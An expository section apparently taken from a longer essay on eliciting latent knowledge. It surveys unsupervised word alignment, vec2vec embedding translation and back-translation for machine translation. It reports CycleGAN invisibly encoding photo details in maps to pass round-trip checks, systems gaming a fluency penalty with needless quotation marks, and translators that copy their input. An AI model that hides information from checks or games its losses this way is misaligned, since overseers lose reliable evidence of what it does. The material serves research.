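Building a dictionary is a smaller problem than translating sentences, and researchers studied it closely between 2017 and 2020. They gave a program two sets of word vectors, such as one learned from English text and one from Spanish text, and tested whether it could match each word with its translation.

A word's vector starts as a list of random numbers, often 300 of them. A program goes through a large body of text and adjusts the numbers so that each word's vector helps predict the words around it. "Cat" and "dog" both appear near "fed", "vet" and "tail", so they get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The method relies on an idea that the linguist Zellig Harris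 published in 1954, that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Similar vectors are only a rough guide to similar meanings, since "great" and "minor" may get similar vectors too.

The individual numbers mean nothing, because a second training run from different random numbers would give every word a different list. But with enough text, the similarities between words should stay roughly the same, and they might be roughly the same in another language too. Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues point out in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019) that German "zwei" should be about as similar to "drei" as "two" is to "three", and about as dissimilar to "Katze" as "two" is to "cat". In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed a similar structure even in English and Vietnamese, and used 5,000 known word pairs to learn a map from one language's vectors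 to another's.

The word vectors of two languages could form the same shape because the languages share meanings, as speakers of both encounter cats and count things. The shapes could also match because the two bodies of text cover similar topics, as the English and Spanish Wikipedias do with their articles on the same cities and chemical elements. Which explanation is right matters for Klingon, because nobody has chosen Klingon texts to match English ones.

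### Four words on a circle

A two-dimensional example shows how shape alone can produce a dictionary. If every vector has length one, each word is a point on a circle, and an angle is enough to describe it. Suppose that training gives these angles:

| English | Angle | Spanish | Angle | Similarity to the other three words in its language, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0° | gato | 100° | 0.87, 0, −0.87 |
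| dog | 30° | perro | 130° | 0.87, 0.5, −1 |
| milk | 90° | leche | 190° | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| two | 210° | dos | 310° | −0.5, −0.87, −1 |

The program has four points on each circle but no information about which ones belong together. If it turns the Spanish circle back by 100°, all four points land on English ones, and "gato" lands on "cat". No other turn works, because the gaps between neighbouring points (30°, 60°, 120° and 150°) are all different. A mirror image doesn't fit either, because it reverses the order of the gaps.

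Now suppose that the words in each language form a square, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The Spanish square fits the English one in four positions, and its mirror image fits in four more. Only one of these eight perfect fits pairs every word with its translation. The square has the kind of symmetry that made rock, paper and scissors interchangeable.

Summary statistics help even less. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that the means and covariances of unpaired vectors can't identify a rotation if the vectors are whitened (rescaled to have equal variance in every direction), because every rotation leaves those statistics unchanged. The square has equal variance in every direction, so turning it by 10° changes neither its mean nor its covariance, although the corners no longer match. The exact positions of the corners narrow the choice to eight,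 and a fifth word at 20° would narrow it to one.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words in 300 dimensions, so an exact symmetry is very unlikely. Finding the right rotation is still hard, because the two shapes match only roughly and there are far too many rotations to try. Specifying one in 300 dimensions takes 44,850 numbers. A search that improves the fit step by step can also get stuck at a wrong rotation that fits better than all those near it.

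### Finding the rotation

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found good rotations with a three-step method. The first step is adversarial. A matrix W moves the source language's vectors into the target language's space, and a discriminator, a small neural network, estimates whether a given vector is a moved source vector or a real target vector. Training improves the discriminator's estimates while adjusting W to make them worse. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, the two sets of vectors overlap.

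An extra adjustment keeps W close to orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it leaves distances unchanged. It also has an exact inverse, so the round-trip test can't help here, and all the evidence has to come from the match between the two clouds.

The second step refines this rough rotation. The program takes frequent words and keeps only pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours. It puts the source vectors of these pairs in the columns of a matrix X and the target vectors in the columns of Y. It then solves what mathematicians call the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

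W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖ = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ.

The minimum is over orthogonal matrices, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so bringing the pairs as close together as possible is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products of the paired vectors. The singular value decomposition splits YXᵀ into a rotation Vᵀ, a stretch Σ and another rotation U. Leaving out the stretch gives UVᵀ, and no orthogonal matrix gives a larger sum. The program can then use the new W to find better pairs and repeat the calculation.

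The third step corrects for hubs. In spaces with many dimensions, a few words are near neighbours of far too many others, so a program that always picks the nearest word picks them too often. Conneau and colleagues replaced the cosine with

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y).

Here r_T(Wx) is the average cosine between the moved source word and its ten nearest target words, and r_S(y) is the average cosine between the target word and its ten nearest moved source words. Suppose "gato" has a cosine of 0.62 with "animal" and 0.60 with "cat", but "animal" is a hub with an r_S of 0.60, while "cat" has an r_S of 0.45. Leaving out r_T, which is the same for both, "animal" scores 1.24 − 0.60 = 0.64 and "cat" scores 1.20 − 0.45 = 0.75, so the program chooses "cat".

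The tests used 1,500 words. For English to Spanish, the adversarial step alone put a correct translation first for 69.8% of words. The hub correction raised this to 75.7%, and refinement raised it to 81.7%. Replacing the adversarial step with a dictionary of 5,000 words gave 81.4%. Accuracy was also about as good as with the dictionary for French (82.3%) and German (74.0%). It was lower for more distant languages, at 44.0% for English to Russian, against 51.7% with the dictionary, and 32.5% for English to Chinese, against 42.7%. Conneau and colleagues also chose their settings without a dictionary, using the average similarity between the 10,000 most frequent source words and their proposed translations, which closely followed the true accuracy.

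All these vectors came from Wikipedia. Conneau and colleagues also tried vectors from general web text for English to Italian, and accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 66.2% for the Wikipedia vectors. The two sets were also trained with different programs, but this probably explains little of the difference. When they used a dictionary to match the languages, switching from web to Wikipedia vectors raised accuracy by nearly 19 points, and only about two of those came from the change of program. They suspected that the Wikipedia vectors did better because words occur together in similar ways in the English and Italian Wikipedias. But the Wikipedia vectors also did better in tests within a single language, so matching subject matter may not explain the whole gain.

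### Starting from similarity profiles

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, replaced the adversarial step with a direct comparison of shapes. Their program computes each word's similarity to all the words in its own language and sorts the results, as in the last column of the table above. It can compare these sorted lists, or profiles, between languages without knowing any translations. In the first example, "dog" and "perro" have the same profile, and no other word shares it. In the square, every word has the profile 0, 0, −1, so the profiles can't show which words match.

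Real profiles match only loosely. For English and Italian, the first dictionary was correct for just 0.52% of words. The rotation computed from it was still better than chance. True translations had an average cosine of 0.112 under this rotation, compared with 0.009 under a random one and 0.582 under the best rotation learned from a real dictionary. A self-learning loop then improved the dictionary by computing a rotation from it, using that rotation to find a new dictionary, and repeating. To avoid getting stuck, the program at first ignored a random 90% of the similarities in each round, then gradually used more of them.

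With this method, average accuracy over ten runs was 48.1% for Italian, 48.2% for German, 37.3% for Spanish and 32.6% for Finnish. The best earlier system with a 5,000-word dictionary had reached 45.3%, 44.1%, 36.6% and 32.9%. When Artetxe and colleagues ran Conneau's method on the same data, it succeeded in only three of ten runs for Italian and in none for Finnish. The texts were mostly general web pages, so the match didn't depend on Wikipedia's parallel coverage, at least for these four European languages. But the profiles were essential, because self-learning failed every time it started from a random dictionary.

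### Where the shapes did not match

In the same year Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested Conneau's method on languages that the original experiments had left out. They compared it with a version that skipped the adversarial step and started from words with the same spelling in both languages. These are the percentages of English words for which each version ranked a correct translation first:

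| English to | No starting dictionary | Starting from identical spellings |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |

Finnish still scored zero with a larger collection of 1.7 billion words. But about one run in ten for Finnish, Greek and Estonian did as well as Turkish, and shortening the vectors from 300 numbers to 40 raised the scores for all three languages to between 13% and 25%. So a usable match must have existed, but the search usually failed to find it.

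Changes to the text or the training had equally large effects. With smaller collections of 1.1 million sentences, English and Spanish still aligned well if both texts came from the same source (Wikipedia, the European Parliament or medical documents). If the sources differed, accuracy fell almost to zero. It also fell to zero when Søgaard and colleagues trained the English vectors to predict a word's neighbours and the Spanish vectors to predict a word from its neighbours. The Spanish vectors agreed with human judgements of similarity about as well under either procedure, so they still captured the words' meanings, but in a shape that the program could not match to the English vectors. This is the clearest evidence from the period that the program needed more than shared meaning to align two languages.

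The newer self-learning method was more robust but still often failed. In 2019 Vulić and colleagues ran it on every pairing of 15 languages, in both directions, and it failed for 87 of the 210 combinations, including every one that started from Korean or Thai. When they gave it 500 or 1,000 word pairs to start with, it never failed and always did better. They measured performance by averaging one divided by the rank of the correct translation, so a perfect score is 1. With 500 pairs, the score for Finnish to Korean rose from 0 to 0.19. In *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning*, Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019) also doubted that good alignments were always possible with little supervision.

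Most of these failures involve the warm start. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, traced zero accuracy on language pairs such as English and Japanese to a first dictionary that fell below the minimum quality self-learning needs. A few hundred correct word pairs are enough to reach that minimum. They contain much less information than the full dictionary, but they start the search near the right solution.

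Some of the poor results blamed on differences between languages may also come from having too little text. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) aligned English with English, varying the amount of text used to train one of the two sets of vectors. Matching each word to itself worked perfectly for frequent words only when that set had a million sentences, and for rarer words only with five million, more than most small languages have on Wikipedia. They then cut the Spanish text down to the size of the Quechua Wikipedia, and the Spanish score fell from 0.572 to 0.037, slightly below Quechua's 0.054. These experiments used a starting dictionary, so they measured how well the shapes of the two sets matched, not whether a program could find the match unaided.

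Vulić and colleagues concluded that poor training and small collections explained much of the mismatch. Their comparison of Spanish with Basque is weak support for this. Matching the two for size and topic and then removing word endings narrowed the gap in scores from 0.291 to 0.129, but mostly because the Spanish scores got worse, while the Basque scores did not improve. Real differences between languages also remain. For example, Spanish "dedo" covers both fingers and toes, so no single English word can occupy the same place, although such cases are fairly rare.

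### What identical spellings and numerals contributed

Shared spellings could clearly act as hidden supervision, since they were enough to make matching work for Finnish, Greek and Estonian, where it had failed without them. Shared numerals could also act as supervision. An earlier version of the self-learning method started from the numerals that both languages use and reached 39.4% for Italian and 26.5% for Finnish, about the same as when it started from 25 word pairs. With the improved loop, Artetxe and colleagues found that numerals and similarity profiles were about equally good starting points.

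There is little sign that such clues explain the results obtained without a starting dictionary. Neither method compares spellings across languages, and the text behind Conneau's vectors had no digits. In Søgaard's English–Spanish test, accuracy was lower for words with the same spelling and meaning (45.9%) than for words with different spellings (62.4%). But the software in these tests builds vectors partly from sequences of letters, so the sets of vectors for related languages might have similar shapes partly because the languages form words in similar ways.

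The successes are therefore mainly evidence for a structural prior, the assumption that two languages' word vectors differ by little more than a rotation. For similar texts in similar languages, this was close enough to true to be useful. The next section describes how the resulting dictionaries helped to start sentence translators.

### vec2vec: translating between text models

An embedding model represents a passage as a single vector, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Different models produce incompatible vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone who had stolen a database of vectors, but had neither the original texts nor the model that produced the vectors, could translate the vectors into those of a model they did have. The texts on both sides are usually in English, and the "languages"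 being translated are the two models' vector spaces.

The vec2vec method first passes a vector through an adapter for the model that produced it. A network shared by both models then turns the result into a common representation, and a second adapter turns that into a vector for either model. One pair of discriminators pushes translated vectors to resemble real ones, and another pushes the two models' common representations to resemble each other. Training also penalizes changes to a vector when it passes through the common representation and back to its own model's space, changes when it is translated to the other model's space and back, and changes in the similarities between vectors after translation.

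Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages for one model and a million different passages for the other. For models built on different underlying networks, the translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others in 82% to 100% of cases. Without translation, the figure was about zero. Three of the models were built on the same earlier network, BERT, and among those the untranslated vector was already closest to the correct target at least 99% of the time. Success on those pairs is therefore not evidence that the translator discovered a correspondence.

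The translated vectors also revealed what the texts were about. For some pairs of models, a program reconstructed text from these vectors, and a language model judged that the reconstructions leaked information for 80% of a sample of 50 emails.

Training was unreliable for unrelated models, with only 3 of 15 runs reaching 80% accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. The main results come from the best of several runs, and someone without matched vectors would need another way to recognise a good run. Jha and colleagues report that removing the round-trip penalty, the similarity penalty or the discriminators on the common representation reduced accuracy to zero for one pair of models. Some of those zeros may have been due to chance, because many runs failed even with nothing removed.

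A simpler replication, Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025), supports this suspicion. It uses neither discriminators nor a round-trip penalty. The program groups each model's vectors into clusters and looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the similarities within the two sets agree best. It repeats this search and keeps the pairing with the best agreement, which it can measure without known pairs of vectors. It then describes every passage by its similarity to the clusters, uses these descriptions to form rough pairs, applies the Procrustes formula and refines the result. Dar reports accuracy at least as good as vec2vec's, using an ordinary processor and 60,000 vectors instead of two million. For these models, the difference between two spaces is therefore little more than a rotation, as it was for English and Spanish words.

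The sources of that similarity are hard to separate. The models differ in architecture and training data, but all of them were trained on human writing to put passages with similar meanings close together. That goal alone could produce similar distances. The passages on the two sides also came from the same dataset of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. Dar explicitly relies on this, expecting the same themes to form clusters on both sides. Neither experiment repeats the test in which word alignment failed, with medical text on one side and parliamentary speeches on the other.

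Jha and colleagues also tested the finished translators on other material. Accuracy was mostly above 80% for tweets. For medical records, it ranged from 1% to 60% between unrelated models, although even the worst result was well above chance. Translation into the space of CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, was correct for 35% of passages with the best source model and for almost none with two others.

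### Do models converge on a shared representation?

vec2vec takes its rationale from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between networks for text and networks for images, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Jha and colleagues assert a stronger version for models with the same kind of data and training objective: the representations become so similar that a program can learn to translate between them without pairs.

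Gröger and colleagues made the main criticism in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Some measures of similarity go up simply because networks are larger, or because researchers compare many layers and report the best match. They shuffled the items to measure how much similarity arises by chance, then corrected the original scores for it. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend in overall similarity then largely disappeared. Larger models were still more alike in which items were close neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not show the same trend.

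Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best match over many layers can remove the trend, so convergence of the overall shape remains an open question. They also note that the original evidence came from overlap between neighbours, which is a much weaker agreement than the hypothesis claims.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, find that more capable text and image models still agree more with each other, provided the captions are clean and informative. But agreement between text and image models remains well below agreement between two models of the same kind. vec2vec's best results therefore come from the easier case, matching models of the same kind. To match text with images, *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) first pools several image models and several text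 models, then looks for a single match between the two groups without using known pairs. Within each group the pairs are known, because all the models in the group process the same inputs.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence that representations converge overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that models might share a statistical model of their data, or even some of the same spurious correlations, without having found a single underlying reality. This possibility matters for eliciting knowledge because two models that learned the same popular misconception would still align on it.

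*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) states that matching two models without pairs is a well-posed problem only if both put the same distances between the same pieces of data. The square shows that equal distances are not always enough. In the diamond vault, the distances are not even equal, because the predictor separates two cases that look identical to a person watching the video.

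## Benchmark tests: learning to translate by back-translation

A dictionary made by matching word vectors translates one word at a time, ignores word order and grammar, and often gives only one sense of a word that has several. In 2018 researchers used such dictionaries as the starting point for systems that translate whole sentences, still without parallel text. Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, identified three features these systems shared: a warm start, a language model or similar task that teaches the system what good sentences look like, and back-translation.

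Back-translation turns unpaired text into training pairs. The system translates a real French sentence into English, probably badly. It then trains its English-to-French direction with the translation as the input and the real French as the correct output. Real English sentences train the French-to-English direction in the same way. Each direction learns to produce real text from faulty inputs, and as it improves, it makes better inputs for the other. Researchers already used this technique to supplement parallel text, and the new systems relied on it entirely.

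### The two losses

In Lample and colleagues' neural system, an encoder turns a sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes a sentence from those numbers. Both languages share the same encoder and decoder, and a marker at the start of the output tells the decoder which language to write. Training minimises the sum of two losses. Let x be a French sentence and y an English one. The denoising loss is

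E[−log P_fr→fr(x | C(x))] + E[−log P_en→en(y | C(y))].

C damages a sentence by dropping some words and swapping others, and E is the average over all the sentences in the collection. P_fr→fr(x | C(x)) is the probability that the model assigns to the original French sentence after reading the damaged one. The loss is small when this probability is high, so the model learns to repair sentences, which requires it to learn the usual word order and phrasing of each language. The back-translation loss is

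E[−log P_fr→en(y | u(y))] + E[−log P_en→fr(x | v(x))],

where u(y) is the model's current French translation of y, and v(x) is its current English translation of x.

Neither loss compares a translation with a correct one. The network could also learn to repair sentences with one part and translate them with another, and then practice with fluent English would not improve its translations. To prevent this, Lample and colleagues used one encoder for both languages and did not give it the input's language.

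For the warm start, they split the words of both languages into pieces from a single shared list and learned a vector for each piece from the two collections combined. Related languages share many pieces. "Nation", for example, is spelled the same in French and English, so it has one vector for both.

They also built a phrase-based system, an older design that translates with a table of phrases and their probabilities. To translate a French sentence x, the system searches for the English sentence y that maximises P(x | y) P(y). The phrase table supplies the first factor, and a language model trained on English supplies the second, which measures fluency. They built the initial table from word vectors, which they aligned with Conneau and colleagues' method. In this table, "heureux" becomes "happy" with probability 0.986.

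### One sentence through two rounds

Suppose that a system starts by translating word for word, and that its initial dictionary is correct except that it swaps "black" and "white".

In the first round, the model translates the real French sentence "le chat noir dort" (the black cat sleeps) as "the cat white sleeps". This gives a training pair for the other direction, with "the cat white sleeps" as the input and "le chat noir dort" as the output. From many such pairs, the English-to-French direction learns to put colours after nouns, as French does, but also to translate "white" as "noir".

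In the second round, the system translates the real English sentence "the white cat sleeps" as "le chat noir dort". The French-to-English direction then learns to translate "le chat noir dort" as "the white cat sleeps". The word order is right because the system learned where colour words go from real English sentences. The colour is still wrong, and both directions have now trained on the mistake.

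Other sentences might correct a model that translates "noir" as "white". "Charbon noir" would come out as "white coal", which is rare in English, so the language model may assign a higher probability to "black" there, and the correction can then spread through later training pairs. This depends on "black" and "white" being used in noticeably different ways.

In a test sentence from Lample and colleagues, back-translation improved some of the wording but left a serious error. The sentence is about a protein in ice cream that reacts with the tongue at neutral pH. The phrase-based system first translated it as "The protein that used in the ice responds with the language and pH neutral". After one round, "that used" had become "that we use". After four rounds, the sentence ended "reacts with the language to a neutral pH", still with "language" instead of "tongue". French "langue" means both,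 and the initial phrase table gave "language" a probability of 0.92 and "tongue" only 0.0005. A table learned from parallel text gave "tongue" 0.0076, about fifteen times as much but still very little, so the initial table was probably not the only cause of the error.

### Scores against supervised systems

Two papers from 2019 improved on these results. Lample and Conneau (2019), in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, extended the warm start from word vectors to the whole network. Before any translation training, they trained the encoder and decoder to fill in missing word pieces in unpaired text from both languages. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2019), in *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation*, first trained a phrase-based system and then used it to start a neural one. In the first round the phrase-based system produced all of the neural system's training pairs,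 and over the next thirty rounds the neural system gradually took over. These are the BLEU scores on two standard tests of news translation:

| Unsupervised system | English to French | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 17.0 | 14.6 |
| Lample and colleagues, neural | 25.1 | 21.0 |
| Lample and colleagues, phrase-based | 28.1 | 22.9 |
| Lample and colleagues, phrase-based then neural | 27.6 | 25.2 |
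| Lample and Conneau | 33.4 | 34.3 |
| Artetxe and colleagues | 36.2 | 34.4 |

BLEU depends on how the scoring program splits text into words, so Artetxe and colleagues rescored their system to compare it with the best 2014 competition entries, which had used parallel text. From English to German, their system scored 21.1 and the 2014 winner 20.6. Their system was about two points behind in both directions between English and French, and two to three points behind from German to English. But supervised translation had also improved since 2014, and by 2018 the best supervised system scored 45.6 from English to French and 35.0 from English to German, compared with 36.2 and 22.5 for the unsupervised system.

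### What the warm start and shared spelling contributed

Lample and colleagues also changed or removed one ingredient of the neural system at a time and measured the effect on English-to-French translation:

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Full system: shared word pieces, vectors learned from mixed text | 25.1 |
| Word pieces, vectors learned separately and then aligned | 22.0 |
| Whole words, vectors learned from mixed text | 21.0 |
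| Whole words, vectors learned separately and then aligned | 18.5 |
| Word pieces, random starting vectors | 10.5 |
| No denoising | 0.0 |
| No back-translation | 0.0 |

The system needed both denoising and back-translation to learn anything. A good warm start more than doubled its score. The version with random vectors still had word pieces in common between French and English, so it doesn't show that back-translation can start from nothing. A name or number written identically in both languages had the same random vector in both from the start.

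The 6.6-point gap between the full system and the one with separately aligned words came largely from shared spelling, a form of hidden supervision. Artetxe and colleagues deliberately used spelling in their phrase-based system, which started by matching identical words and gave extra weight to translations spelled like the original. An earlier system had translated "Sunday Telegraph" as "The Times of London" and the number 34 as 32, presumably because newspaper names appear in similar contexts, as do numbers. The phrase-based system translated both correctly in the same sentences.

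Spelling was not essential, though. Lample and colleagues' phrase-based system also translated from Russian, which has a different alphabet, with a warm start that came only from the shapes of the two sets of word vectors. It initially scored 8.1, and back-translation roughly doubled that to 16.6. From Urdu, the system scored 12.3, while a supervised system trained on 800,000 noisy sentence pairs scored 9.8. For Urdu, however, Lample and colleagues used 1,800 sentence pairs to tune their system's settings.

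### Where the method failed

In 2020 two groups tested these methods under less favourable conditions. Kim, Graça and Ney, in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, ran Lample and Conneau's software on five languages paired with English. Its scores for translation into English, with those of ordinary supervised systems in parentheses, were 23.8 from German (39.5), 12.0 from Russian (29.1), 2.0 from Kazakh (10.3), 1.5 from Chinese (26.2) and 0.6 from Gujarati (9.9). The German score is lower than the 34.3 Lample and Conneau reported, perhaps because Kim and colleagues used a smaller network and a different test set.

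They also measured how much parallel text was needed to match the unsupervised method. For German, 50,000 sentence pairs plus back-translation were enough to beat an unsupervised system trained on 100 million sentences in each language. For Russian, 20,000 pairs were enough. The unsupervised system had an advantage because its training text was news, like the test text, while the sentence pairs came from many kinds of text.

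More unpaired text did little to close the gap. With one million German and English sentences, the system scored within about two points of its result with 100 million, and it hardly improved beyond 20 million. In Goldwasser and colleagues' theory, error also stops falling at some point, because the texts contain no further information about how to translate. Here the method may be the limit instead, since unpaired German and English text could well contain evidence that back-translation does not use.

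The subject matter of the two collections affected translation scores more than their size did. When Kim and colleagues kept English news but replaced German news with political documents, the German-to-English score fell from 23.3 to 11.5. The same change lowered the Russian-to-English score from 11.9 to 2.3. For Chinese, they compared 1.7 million sentences collected automatically from news websites, mostly in the same years as the English text, with 28.6 million sentences from news agencies between 1995 and 2008. English-to-Chinese translation scored 15.1 with the small collection and 1.9 with the large one.

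Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, separated the effect of subject matter from the effect of hidden translations. They ran Artetxe and colleagues' method on United Nations documents, which exist in several languages. In one test, they gave the program both versions of the same documents without indicating which sentences matched. In another, they took the two languages from different halves of the collection, so that the program never had both a sentence and its translation. In a third, they combined United Nations documents in French or Russian with general web text in English.

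| Training text | French to English | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, paired documents | 29.9 | 26.9 |
| Unsupervised, same documents without the pairing | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| Unsupervised, different halves of the collection | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| Unsupervised, United Nations documents and web text | 3.9 | 0.7 |

Removing the hidden translations lowered the score by only 0.6 points for French and 2.5 for Russian, so the program had not depended on them. It translated very poorly, however, when the texts in the two languages no longer matched in subject matter. Web text did not cause this, because the program scored 22.4 from French with web text on both sides.

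Chance also had a large effect. A second run on the mismatched French and English texts scored 17.4 instead of 3.9. Marchisio and colleagues repeated the early steps of this experiment several times and found that the initial dictionary was either almost entirely wrong or about 15% to 17% correct. Repeating only the alignment step gave stable results, so the difference came from random variation in the word vectors. The system scored 0.2 for Sinhala and 0.4 for Nepali, which have little good-quality text and differ from English in both script and language family.

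Back-translation did not make up for too little pretraining. Kim and colleagues pretrained one network on 10,000 sentences and another on 20 million, then trained both by back-translation on varying amounts of text. The network pretrained on 10,000 sentences never became a usable translator, however much text they gave it, while the other reached 20 BLEU with 100,000 sentences of back-translation training.

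One of their examples closely resembles the black cat error. A system translated the German "Vier Karten" (four maps) as "Eight things". It had learned that "vier" is a number, but "four" and "eight" appear in such similar contexts that it could not determine which one. Kim and colleagues conclude that back-translation alone cannot teach these distinctions. Similar spellings can sometimes teach them, but not between languages with different alphabets.

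### Why a perfect round trip proves little

People have long checked translations they can't read by having them translated back into the original language. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a 1990 proposal to use back-translation for this purpose. People who can't read the translation are in a similar position to Christiano's developers.

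Translators can pass every round-trip test and still be wrong, as the rock-paper-scissors example showed. Kim and colleagues point out that the back-translation loss does not require the intermediate sentence to be in the other language, so the easiest way to pass is to copy the input. Some of their weaker systems did copy, leaving Chinese or Russian words in the English output.

One test of back-translation used two artificial languages, one written in lowercase letters and the other in capitals. A correct translator turns each letter into the same letter in the other case. When the two forms of a letter started with the same vector, the system learned this in all ten runs. When they started with different vectors, it succeeded in only two of ten. But all twenty runs ended with a round-trip loss of zero, so the loss could not be used to tell which runs had learned to translate correctly.

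A system can also produce a plausible translation and hide the original inside it. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that CycleGAN, the image translator from the section on proofs, did this after training on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. CycleGAN's map of it was plain grey in that area, but when CycleGAN turned the map back into a photograph, the dots returned in exactly the same places.

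Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the map and found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that looked empty. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice in the map, spoiled the reconstruction. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed it. Smoother noise had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint pattern, not in the visible streets and buildings.

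They attribute this to the photographs containing more information than the maps. Many photographs correspond to the same map, since a map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. An ordinary map therefore lacks the details needed to reconstruct the original photograph exactly, but training penalised every detail missing from the reconstruction. CycleGAN was also trained to make maps that looked right, so it produced maps that did, with the missing details invisibly encoded in them.

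Training put less pressure on Lample and colleagues' translator to do this. CycleGAN's training adjusts the first network to make the second network's task easier. Lample and colleagues treated each back-translation as a fixed input and did not adjust the translation direction that produced it, mainly for simplicity and because the alternative had not improved their results. Sentences in languages such as French and English also differ much less in how much they can express than photographs and maps do. The danger is greater when the output has to leave a lot out, as in attempts to describe a model's activations in English and then reconstruct them from the description.

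Adding a test for fluency helps, but a system can exploit that too. Artetxe and colleagues tuned their phrase-based system to minimise a round-trip loss plus a penalty for output that was less predictable per word than real text. At first the system added unnecessary quotation marks, which looked natural in context and lowered the average unpredictability per word, so they had to add a penalty for length.

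In practice, round-trip scores were still a useful guide to which version of a system to keep. Lample and colleagues found that the scores closely followed real translation quality for the Transformer, but not always for an older network design. For the older design, they used 100 sentence pairs to help choose between versions.

### Drawing translations out of GPT-3

The systems described so far were pretrained before they learned to translate. Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural machine translation with generative language models only*, started from a language model that could already translate a little when prompted, which makes their work the closest of these experiments to Christiano's Klingon case.

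They first asked GPT-3 to translate about a thousand sentences in each direction, with an instruction but no examples. They then gave a smaller model of the same family three of these translations at a time as examples in its prompt, and had it translate four million sentences in each direction. Next they trained the smaller model to give the same translations without the examples. Finally, they reversed the pairs for back-translation and continued for 40 rounds, each with a million new translations in each direction.

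With examples in the prompt, a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 14.3 on translation from English to French. Training it on its own translations raised the score to 22.2. The first pass of back-translation raised it to 34.7, and the 40 further rounds raised it to 39.1. When Han and colleagues used the full GPT-3 to produce the initial translations and added more web text, the final score was 42.1. Under the scoring used for earlier systems, this was 41.7, about the same as a leading supervised system from 2017.

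GPT-3's translations worked about as well as human ones for the warm start. Using real sentence pairs as the examples in the prompt raised the final score only from 39.1 to 39.4, and three real pairs worked almost as well as 2,048.

Han and colleagues concluded that the pretrained models were "merely misaligned rather than deficient in knowledge about French". Their main evidence is the increase from 22.2 to 34.7, which came from training the model on its own translations. GPT-3 models are trained on far more English than French and are better at writing English, and the reversed pairs trained them to write French. This fits the idea that the models already have a latent understanding, which a method only has to extract.

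But back-translation also taught the models something. The smallest one, with 125 million parameters, scored about 1 from English to French when prompted with examples, and 30.5 at the end of training. It is unlikely to have had all of this ability beforehand, since it trained on tens of millions of sentences in between. There may also have been hidden supervision. Han and colleagues say that web text on this scale is virtually guaranteed to contain some English sentences with their French translations, so GPT-3 may have learned to translate partly from those.

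Christiano objected that such methods might not use everything the model had learned, and might stop working as models grew. The results from 2020 support the first objection, since adding tens of millions of sentences hardly improved the translations. Han and colleagues' results support it for prompting, because a prompted model translated much worse than the same model could after a little training. Their results are more encouraging about larger models, which finished with higher scores in both directions. But they lacked the computing power to apply the full method to GPT-3 itself. Prompted with real examples, GPT-3 scored 39.2 from French to English, slightly more than the 38.0 of their best system. Nobody could say how much more GPT-3 understood, because a BLEU score measures the translations a system produces, and there is no separate measure of what it knows.

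He also said a translator should explain its uncertainty, and none of these systems does. The phrase-based system did attach probabilities to its choices, but it gave "language" a probability of 92% in a case where the correct translation was "tongue".

### Unsupervised translation in 2026

Research on translation without any parallel text continues, with modest gains. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) train several unsupervised systems for the same two languages, each with a different third language added. They average the systems' predictions to produce better translations, then train every system on those translations. This raised chrF, a score based on overlapping sequences of characters, by 1.7 points for translation from English and 0.67 points for translation into English.

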